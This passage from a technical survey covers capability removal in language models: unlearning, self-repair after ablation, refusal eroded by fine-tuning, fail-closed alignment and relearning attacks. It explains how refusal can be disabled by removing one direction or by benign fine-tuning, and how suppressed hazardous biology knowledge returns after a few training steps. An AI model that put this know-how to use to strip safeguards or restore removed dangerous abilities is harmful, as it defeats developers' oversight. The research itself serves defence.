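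*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this last problem by training the model itself to keep the chosen features inactive. The method selects features in several layers that are active much more often and more strongly on hazardous texts than on harmless texts from the same field. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress those features on the hazardous texts while keeping its activations on the harmless ones close to the original. The table gives the results for biology, with completeness calculated from a chance level of 25%. Fluency is a score from 0 to 2 that another language model gave to continuations of sentences about the field.

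| Model | Version | Hazardous biology | Completeness | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 68.3% | – | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5% | 78% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9% | 86% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 55.3% | – | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8% | 91% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
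| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7% | 85% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP removed most of the measured knowledge and damaged ordinary biology knowledge much less than RMU did. It still reduced fluency, by more than a third in Llama-3.1-8B. The benefit was smaller on cybersecurity, partly because the models had little cybersecurity knowledge to remove. Gemma-2-2B started at 33.9%, only nine points above guessing. The original model also scored higher than the CRISP version, 52.6 to 49.0, on the study's combined measure of forgetting, retention and fluency.

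The suppressed features also covered more than the dangerous topics they were meant to represent. In Gemma-2-2B they included features for vaccines, viral infections and the COVID-19 pandemic. The test of ordinary biology used high-school and college questions, so it may not detect a loss of harmless knowledge about vaccines or public health. Another feature was labelled as being about flowers but also responded to text about viruses copying their genomes, so the labels are not a reliable guide to the side effects.

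These results do not establish that the knowledge depended on the chosen features. Fine-tuning can change many other parts of how a model processes the hazardous texts, and Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some of the knowledge may survive elsewhere in the network. Farrell and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Arditi and Chughtai removed a single direction from a model trained with RMU and recovered a significant fraction of the missing knowledge. The training had worked partly by adding a mechanism that blocked knowledge still in the model. CRISP could produce a low multiple-choice score either by removing the knowledge or by blocking it in this way.

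## How the rest of the network makes up for a removed part

Removing a component changes the input to every later layer, and the resulting changes in those layers often partly restore the lost behaviour. This *self-repair* happens within the same run of the model, without retraining. It can make an important component look unimportant, and it can preserve an ability after the components that normally produce it have been removed. Researchers first described it in a language model in 2022. They still disagree about whether other components start compensating after the removal or were already counteracting the removed component.

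### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gave the right name a higher raw output score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56.

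Three *name mover heads* do most of the last step, attending to the right name and copying it to the output. The researchers ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5%. The researchers then searched the damaged model for heads that now affected the answer directly and found new ones. They called the eight strongest *backup name mover heads*.

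In the intact model, only four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mainly copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also found two *negative name mover heads*, which lower the score of whichever name they attend to. McDougall and colleagues later showed that one of these suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. Ablating the name movers therefore weakens this suppression, which offsets part of the loss.

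Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any single part.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* showed that self-repair also occurs in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, including one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on a different prompt, repeating this with 15 replacement prompts. For every layer they measured the *direct effect*, how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer if nothing else changes.

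After an ablation, a later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than before. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The second response became more important with depth. When the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs, and the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how strongly later layers compensated.

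### Normalisation and opposing neurons

Removing a whole layer does a lot of damage, so the response might have been a reaction to unusually severe damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads on ordinary text rather than one narrow task. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the final score that is not lost when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3.

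Self-repair occurred for many attention heads in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied from word to word. When the same head was removed, the rest of the network could compensate for almost none of the loss on one word and overcompensate on another, so that the model did better on that word without the head.

Part of the compensation comes from normalization. Before a transformer computes its output scores, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of that vector's size. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector makes the vector longer. Removing the head shortens it, so dividing by the smaller size leaves the remaining parts larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to get a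 usable average. Zero ablation changed the vector's size the most, and for one head in a small model it sometimes raised the score of the correct word.

The other mechanism they identified involves neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose a head adds 10 points to a word's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 7, for a net gain of 3. Ablating the head also removes the input that triggers the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The 7-point difference looks like repair, but it arises only because the neuron no longer subtracts.

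A few neurons can do much of the compensating. In over 40% of the cases examined for one attention head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the words. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

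### Opposition that exists before the damage

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes the compensation to a more general version of the opposing neuron. It argues that the components that seem to compensate always respond to the component in question, and that removing it only makes this visible.

They tested four chat models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". In each model, they found a *core* of one or two neurons that strongly supported the right verdict. They changed the core's activation and measured how later components responded.

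#### The dose axis

An ablation compares two states, with the component and without it. Two points can't show whether a later component responds gradually or switches on at some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the core's activation in steps, which they call *doses* and write as λ:

activation = midpoint + λ × (value on this statement − value on its partner) / 2

The midpoint is the average of a core neuron's activations on a true statement and on its false partner. If these activations are 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4. For the true statement, a dose of +1 keeps the activation at 6 and leaves the model intact. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which carries no information about whether the statement is true. A dose of −1 inverts the signal by setting the activation to 2, its normal value for the false statement.

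At each dose, the researchers then measured a later component's contribution to the verdict. They replaced the component's activation with its activation on the partner statement, with the partner's core neuron held at the matching dose, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. This drop is the component's contribution, which is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it.

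#### The law

They found that a component's contribution, *E*, changes approximately in a straight line with the dose:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

*Own* is what the component contributes at dose 0, using information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ (gamma) is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is called a *counterweight* because it supports the right answer less when the core's signal is strong. A component with a positive γ is called a *relay* because it passes the signal on.

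A hypothetical counterweight with own = 0.2 and γ = −0.8 contributes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in the intact model, which opposes the right answer. At dose 0 it contributes +0.2, which supports the right answer. An experimenter who saw only these two states might conclude that the damage had activated a backup, but own and γ are the same in both.

The table compares this case with another invented one and with the fitted lines for three real neurons.

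| Component | own | γ | Intact (λ = +1) | Signal removed (λ = 0) | Signal inverted (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented counterweight | 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +1.00 |
| Invented silent backup | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.00 | +0.80 | +1.60 |
| Strongest counterweight in Gemma | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Strongest counterweight in Qwen | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
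| A relay in Qwen | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

When the signal disappears, the two strongest real counterweights oppose the right answer less, but they do not start to support it. The same is true of the strongest counterweights in Llama and Mistral. This weaker opposition is enough to reduce the damage from an ablation.

#### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 components that come after a core neuron, most of them MLP neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They chose the 81 components because their weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "wrong", so the proportion of counterweights may differ among components in general.

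To test the lines, they were fitted at doses +1, 0 and −1 and used to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions accounted for from 65% of the variation in Mistral to 91% in Llama. This required separate values of *own* for true and false statements. With a single value for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each component's average.

The half doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might predict them well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error after adjusting for measurement precision. The straight line is an approximation, and it fails beyond dose −1, where most components respond less and less to further changes. The results do show that the response changes gradually between the intact state and full inversion.

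Two further results suggest that the opposition is a lasting property of the network. The leading counterweights responded the same way in the base versions of all four models, so chat training did not create them. The size of a component's slope also correlated with how closely its input weights matched the direction the core writes to (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). However, this match does not indicate whether the slope is positive or negative, and it correlates about equally well with the component's contribution in the intact model.

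The law also applies to much of the circuit in which researchers first saw self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose of two name mover heads in GPT-2 Small and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and they classify five of them as backups. The strongest counterweight was the head that suppresses the model's current prediction, with a slope seven times as steep as the next.

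Normalisation plays little part in these results, explaining at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights that were checked. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because that estimate was for heads whose removal shrinks the residual stream, and inverting a neuron does not necessarily shrink it.

### How much one or two neurons carry

The core neurons account for a surprisingly large part of a model's verdict. The measure is its preference for the right answer on true statements plus its preference for the right answer on false ones. Inverting one neuron in Llama reduced this sum by 52.7%. Inverting two reduced it by 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral.

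These figures overstate the effect of deleting the neurons, because an inverted neuron pushes the network toward the wrong answer. If the total also changes roughly linearly, the loss from removing the signal would be about half as large, or 26% to 28%.

All four models still preferred the right answer on average when the core was inverted. The preference reversed only at the next dose tested, −3, which forces the neurons well beyond the values they normally take for the pair. The rest of the network therefore holds enough information to outweigh an inverted core. The verdict is highly concentrated, but it does not depend entirely on one or two neurons.

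Counterweights explain only part of the remaining preference for the right answer, and their share varies between models. In Gemma, one counterweight restored 17% of what the inversion had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, the strongest counterweight restored about 1% on true statements. Much of the remaining preference must come from components that already supported the right answer before the inversion.

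The experiment covers one task and a single word of output, using only statements that the models already classified correctly. A model has many more chances to recover or go wrong in a long answer. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights might also explain why refusal or unlearned knowledge partly survives an ablation, but they have not tested this.

### Already opposed, or recruited after damage

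The rival view is that some components do nothing for a task until the usual ones fail. Rushing and Nanda describe one way this could work, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. An early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head able to do the task does it and writes a signal that it is complete. If someone ablates that head, the signal that the task needs doing remains, and a later head does the task instead.

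They have some evidence for this. When they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 Small the residual stream that name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. They also found a head in a larger GPT-2 model that did less of its usual work when they fed its own output back into its input, as if that output signalled that the work was done. But other heads, including some that detect repeated patterns, did not seem to have backups. Some tasks may be too basic or too complex for several heads to attempt in turn.

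*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also treats backups as dormant. Its method removes a main set of components, then ranks the others by how much more ablating each one matters than it did before the removal. The method recovered the known backups in GPT-2 Small, and the researchers also applied it to eight other models from six architecture families. They prove that measuring each component separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

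That proof is compatible with the dose law. The invented silent backup in the table contributes nothing in the intact model because its own support and its opposition to the core happen to cancel, so ablating it there would have no effect. It still follows the law exactly, with a slope of −0.8. In such a case, a counterweight and a dormant backup are not really different, and the part's role appears only when someone changes the core as well.

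The two accounts differ over whether some components stay inactive until the core's signal falls below a threshold. Reducing that signal in small doses could reveal such a component, because its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found gradual responses instead, but acknowledge that they have not ruled out true backups elsewhere. The way they selected components could also have missed a backup whose output does not directly affect words for truth and falsity. The evidence best supports the view that standing opposition explains much of the self-repair researchers have examined closely, and that some ablations may also activate backups.

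### What this means for testing a capability switch

A researcher studying what a component does may want to exclude self-repair from the measurement, for instance by holding the normalisation fixed. A developer testing a capability switch should include self-repair and score the model's final behaviour, because the modified model still has any ability that its later layers restore.

#### Overrating and underrating a component

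A component with a large direct effect on the output can seem more useful for disabling an ability than it is. For example, the three name mover heads write the answer to the output, but removing all of them had almost no effect. Inverting a component can mislead in the same way, as could the activation swaps in Han and colleagues' study.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a component is unimportant because removing it alone has little effect. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small still did well on the name task when they removed any single MLP except the first, but could not do the task at all when they removed all the MLPs after the first.

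#### Testing several doses

Standard ablations don't apply a fixed dose. In the earlier example, the neuron's activation was 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives the true statement a dose of −2, which is beyond full inversion. The false statement gets a dose of +2, which strengthens the normal signal. The neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, but it now pushes the model towards "false" on both. Testing only true statements would therefore overestimate the neuron's importance, and testing only false ones would underestimate it.

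Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but not for every pair. Suppose the neuron's average is 4 and its values on a particular pair are 5.2 and 4.8. Setting it to 4 then amounts to a dose of −5 for the first statement, because the two values are so close. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1. For one name mover head in GPT-2 Small, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of pairs.

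If the switch deletes the component, the result at zero determines whether the switch works on a given input. Testing other doses helps show why. A loss that appears at zero but not at the neutral dose probably comes from the bias that zero introduces, and it might disappear on inputs where the component's normal value is close to zero.

#### Testing components together

Disabling an ability may also require removing the components that compensate for the main set. A direct way to find candidates is to measure how much more each component matters after the main set is removed, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The match between weights can also suggest where to look first, at least for components that respond directly to the main set.

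The combined effect is hard to predict from separate tests. When both core neurons in Mistral were inverted, the counterweights responded by more than the sum of their responses to each neuron alone. In Gemma, the joint response was slightly smaller than the sum (0.43 against 0.47). One compensator can also obscure another's response. The response of one negative name mover head in GPT-2 Small was not linear at first, because the head received much of the core's signal through the other negative name mover. When Ahmad and colleagues fixed the other head along with the core, the response became nearly linear and almost four times as steep.

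Removing every component that seems to compensate can also be a mistake. With the core inverted in Gemma, neutralising the strongest counterweight reduced the remaining preference for the right answer on true statements by 31%, so that counterweight had come to support the right answer. In Qwen, the same operation raised the preference from 1.12 to 1.50, because the strongest counterweight still opposed the right answer. A switch that also removes a neuron like the one in Qwen could leave more of the ability intact.

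## How further training moves or restores a disabled ability

Unlike self-repair, further training changes the weights, and it can make a capability switch fail in three ways. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally move a bottleneck, so that a switch built for the old model no longer acts on the right components. Training with the bottleneck ablated rewards the network for producing the same behaviour without it. Someone can also deliberately fine-tune the model to restore a disabled ability, often with very little data.

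### Shifts that nobody intended

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on general instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics or medical questions. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests they answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, refused to help with a bank robbery before fine-tuning. It gave a plan after 200 training steps on general instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics.

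A model that refuses less may have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them without acting on the difference. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each original model's activations and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original models, in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other versions.

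Fine-tuning had therefore preserved the information about harm but disturbed the gate that turns it into a refusal. Some of the change just before the answer is unrelated to harm, since a classifier for the length of the request also got worse there. But only the harm classifier's decline closely tracked the loss of refusal.

The shift needs little training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation before the answer had fallen to a median of 50% after 25 of the 200 steps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that training on 100 harmless examples substantially damaged refusal. In one condition, choosing the examples whose gradients conflicted least with refusal lowered the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) from 83.0% to 54.2%, which was still high.

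*RefusalGuard* (2026) studies three ways that training a model on a new task could damage its refusal of harmful requests. The model's activations on those requests may move away from the directions that control refusal, those directions may themselves change, or the training may push activations along directions that refusal also uses. A change in the directions would be especially bad for a capability switch that removes a fixed direction, because the ability could come to depend on a direction that the switch doesn't remove.

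Competences also appear to move during training. *Induction heads* are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B" and a later "A" they predict "B". *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) searched for them at successive points in the initial training of three models with about one billion parameters. Of all the heads in either the first set to form or the final set, only 29% to 33% were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had almost entirely lost the role by the end. In OLMo, all the early heads kept the role and others joined them. A switch built from the early heads would have become useless in OLMoE and incomplete in OLMo.

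Fine-tuning is far shorter than initial training, and some bottlenecks barely move during it. Super weights keep their coordinates in chat versions of a model, and retrieval heads mostly stay the same. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, found a partial shift when they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to complete a sentence with the right name. The original name mover heads became stronger, and some of the backup heads turned into name movers. After three passes through the data, new components supplied 2.2 points of the 11.5-point gap between the two names, and a deletion designed for the original model would have missed these components. After 100 passes their share was below 2%, so fine-tuning had mostly strengthened the old bottleneck.

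### Training while the bottleneck is ablated

Because refusal in many models depends on one direction, a cleverly written prompt that suppresses this direction can make the model comply. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such a safeguard *fail-open*, since losing one part of it lets everything through. They wanted a *fail-closed* model, which keeps refusing when one route to refusal fails. Their method builds the extra routes in ten rounds:

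1. Search the current model for a direction that controls refusal both when added and when removed.
2. Put this direction on a list with all those from earlier rounds.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests while removing every direction on the list from the activations, at every layer and token.
4. Alongside this, fine-tune it on harmless requests with nothing removed, penalising any departure from the original model's answers.
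5. Return to the first step with the retrained model.

The directions on the list can overlap, so subtracting them one by one from the original activation would remove the shared part twice. Coalson and Hong first convert them into perpendicular directions *q*₁ to *q*ₖ of length one that span the same space. They then replace each activation *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *q*₁) *q*₁ − … − (*h* · *q*ₖ) *q*ₖ

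Removing the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation (1, 1, 5) should give (0, 0, 5), because together the directions span the first two entries. Subtracting the component along each direction separately, with both computed from the original activation, would give (−0.84, −0.12, 5), which overshoots zero in both entries.

The third step creates redundancy. While a direction is removed throughout the model, nothing the model writes along it can affect the output, so strengthening it can't reduce the training error. Only changes that produce a refusal in some other way can reduce it. This step also doesn't erase the old routes. In three finished models, between four and six of the ten directions could still induce refusals when added alone.

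#### Robustness and cost

Coalson and Hong tested five chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, against six kinds of *jailbreak* (prompts designed to get round refusal). The table compares averages for the original models, the new method and two other defences, DeepRefusal and LAT (latent adversarial training). DeepRefusal also trains the model under ablation, but removes a single direction at random layers and tokens. LAT disturbs the activations in whatever way best provokes harmful answers, then trains the model to resist.

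| Average over five models | Original | DeepRefusal | LAT | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 28.4% | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary requests answered | 98.4% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 92.4% | 59.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy on general tests | 63.4% | 62.8% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Conversation quality (out of 10) | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

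The method's advantage over LAT in attack success is not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Its advantage in helpfulness is clearer, since it reduces helpfulness less than its rivals do. Compliance with harmless requests, averaged equally across the two kinds, fell from 95.4% to 88.5%, almost entirely because the models refused more of the suspicious-looking ones. The training data included 200 other prompts from the same test of suspicious-looking requests, which probably helped.

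Results also vary between models and attacks. One jailbreak still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma-2-9B. An attack that supplies the opening words of the model's answer succeeded at least 83.5% of the time against Llama-3-8B. On Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model from IBM, DeepRefusal had the lower attack success rate (0.7% versus 1.9%), but it answered only 64.9% of harmless requests, versus 99.8%.

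#### One direction at a time

Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama-3-8B in which each round removed only the newest direction and left the older ones available. Both this version and the fully trained one acquired several directions that could cause refusal, and in each, adding any one of five directions cut compliance with harmless requests below 80%. But removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate to 97% in this version and to only 1% in the fully trained one. The number of directions that can trigger a behaviour is therefore a poor measure of redundancy, as the cones of refusal directions also showed.

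The 1% figure is low partly because the last round of training required the model to refuse with all ten directions removed. A harder test is to search the finished model for new directions. Removing one of these gave an average attack success rate of 2.5% across four models and two search methods, compared with about 75% for the original models. In Llama-3-8B, though, removing one new direction raised the rate to 17%. These tests removed new directions one at a time, so removing several together might have a larger effect.

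Deleting neurons also still disabled refusal after fail-closed training, but it reduced general accuracy more. In three of the four original models that Coalson and Hong tested this way, deleting neurons tied to refusal raised the attack success rate to at least 85% while general accuracy fell by less than 8%. After fail-closed training, the rate did not pass 85% until accuracy had fallen by about 19%. Refusal had become harder to separate from the rest of the network, as redundancy should make deletion less selective.

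#### From refusal to competences

Redundancy is useful in a safeguard such as refusal, but the same procedure would defeat a switch meant to disable a dangerous skill. Someone could ablate the bottleneck that the switch removes, train the model to perform the skill anyway, and repeat. The model would then have several routes to the skill, and the switch would remove only one. This is an inference, since Coalson and Hong tested only refusal.

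The procedure requires methods for finding and ablating the relevant components, as well as examples of the wanted behaviour. All of these exist for many abilities. Networks can also divide an ability among several components. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer in which several induction heads contribute additively to one ability.

But refusal should be easier to rebuild than a competence, because it only controls whether the model answers. If the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as it could throughout Cao and colleagues' experiments, retraining only has to connect that information to a short stock reply. A competence includes the knowledge itself, so rebuilding it elsewhere in the network may take many more weights and much more data. The inference from refusal to other abilities is therefore stronger for a compact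 skill such as copying than for a large body of knowledge such as virology. Repeating the procedure on retrieval heads, or on the weights that MathNeuro selects for mathematics, would test it directly.

A mild version of this problem can occur without an attacker. If a developer disables an ability and then keeps training the model on data where the ability would help, that training amounts to one round of the same procedure.

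### Restoring an ability on purpose

In an early test, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*) trained small language models to recognise the names of people, places and organisations, deleted the half of each model's neurons most strongly associated with place names, and retrained the models on the same task. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed names and false alarms. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the deletion lowered the score from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining with two passes through about 15,000 sentences raised it to 0.915, and eight passes raised it to 0.928.

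After retraining, the concept of place names reappeared in a different part of the network. Before the deletion, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons strongly associated with place names, at 22%. After retraining, the largest share was two layers earlier, at 20%, and the last layer had only 9%. The neurons that came to represent place names had often responded to related words before. One that originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese". In the larger GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly over the layers.

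This is weaker evidence about bottlenecks than it looks, because half of all neurons is not a small part of a network. In DistilGPT2, deleting the selected half lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so the selected neurons were not a bottleneck in that model. The models had also needed only three passes to learn the task, so they may have relearned it using their remaining general knowledge of language rather than recovered something that had survived.

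An ability can also return to its old location. Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to complete sentences with the wrong name, which changed the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.55 to −11.06. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original heads resumed their old roles. The first round of training had altered these heads without deleting them, so the second could repair them. That may be why the ability returned to the same heads here but moved in Lo and colleagues' experiment.

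#### Knowledge that unlearning had suppressed

Larger models recover much faster after unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions, and each method brought the score close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then altered the models' weights or activations in several ways. Fine-tuning was especially effective, although it never used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. The table lists each method by its usual abbreviation, with the score after the most effective alteration.

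| Unlearning method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after tampering | Share of the loss recovered | Conversation quality (original 7.8 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | all | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |
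| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 85% | 7.8 |

For six of the eight methods, a single training step restored more than 25 percentage points on a broad biology test. The model was fine-tuned on biology papers or general encyclopedia articles, not the test questions. So few texts are unlikely to have taught it the answers, which means most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which scored 64.8% on the same biology questions before unlearning. A method that changed the whole network lowered the score to 38.9%, but 25 steps of fine-tuning on 100 biology examples raised it to 61.0%. A new method that changes only selected parts of the network slowed the recovery, but the score still reached 58.4% after 100 steps, leaving a completeness of only 16%. *BLADE* (2026), another new method, removed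 nearly all trace of some invented facts in initial tests, but fine-tuning the model on those facts still weakens the removal.

### Hidden or absent

How quickly a model relearns an ability is a clue to whether an ablation or unlearning method removed it or only blocked it. A blocked ability is still in the weights, so a small change can restore it. If the ability is gone, the model has to learn it from the new data, which should take about as long as it would for a similar model that never had it.

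Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the *oracle*, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. The same happened with multiplication and division in models that had kept addition and subtraction.

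Few models have an oracle for comparison, because making one means training from scratch on filtered data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test that doesn't need one. The experimenter unlearns a set of facts, fine-tunes the model on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If the model recovers the second half, which wasn't in the fine-tuning data, that suggests the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. The test works best when neither half can be inferred from the other.

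Stronger evidence that the knowledge stays in the model comes from recoveries that use no relevant data, and so could not have taught it again. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on a model trained with RMU. Removing certain directions from the model's activations, without changing its weights, restored its biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) cites work in which forgotten information returned after *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower precision.

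#### Why slow relearning proves less

Fast relearning is good evidence of a hidden ability if the comparison is fair. Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the model may be too damaged to learn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions that had kept their general abilities regained 27 and 30 percentage points on the forgotten subjects, while those whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. The collapsed models would have looked the most secure if relearning had been the only test. TAR's result in the table needs the same caution, because that model could barely hold a conversation.

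A disabled ability may also recover slowly because the experimenter chose poor training settings. Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model at several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery, which is a better guide to how quickly a determined person could restore the ability. This result still covers only the kinds of training they tried.

Any removal can only be so durable, because even a model that never had an ability can learn it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) treats this as a separate problem and tries to make models resist learning a forbidden skill for the first time as well as recovering one. For removal alone, the fair test is to compare how fast the model relearns the ability with how fast the oracle learns it.

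### Training that resists tampering

One method, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), prepares a model to resist relearning by repeatedly simulating fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusting the weights to make the attacks less effective. It kept the biology score at 36% in Che and colleagues' tests, by far the best result, but conversation quality fell from 7.8 to 1.2 and MMLU from 64% to 54%. Because of these losses, Che and colleagues regard its robustness as unremarkable.

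Ordinary unlearning can leave the weights in a narrow dip in the training error, where a small change is enough to bring the ability back. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) instead looks for a wide, flat region, where nearby weights also lack the ability. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that combining SAM with one unlearning method matched TAR's robustness with far less computation. In Lee and colleagues' language and arithmetic tests, however, models trained with SAM or with RepNoise lost much of their resistance as the fine-tuning became more intensive.

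*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation. It finds that simple unlearning methods and SAM separate forgotten from retained material mostly along the directions in which activations vary most, and that relearning easily reverses changes there. Its own method also changes the directions in which activations vary little, where more of the unlearning survives. On cybersecurity questions, the model's accuracy after an attack was markedly lower with this method.

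Comparisons between such defences are still unreliable. Each study had chosen its own attacks and measures, and *TamperBench* (2026) responded by testing 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode when the training continues. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) warns that a safeguard which leaves harmful knowledge in place is also vulnerable to simpler methods that need no training.

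### Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh one

In *distillation*, a new model, the *student*, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model, the *teacher*. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it should not be able to learn an ability that the teacher still has but that its outputs no longer show.

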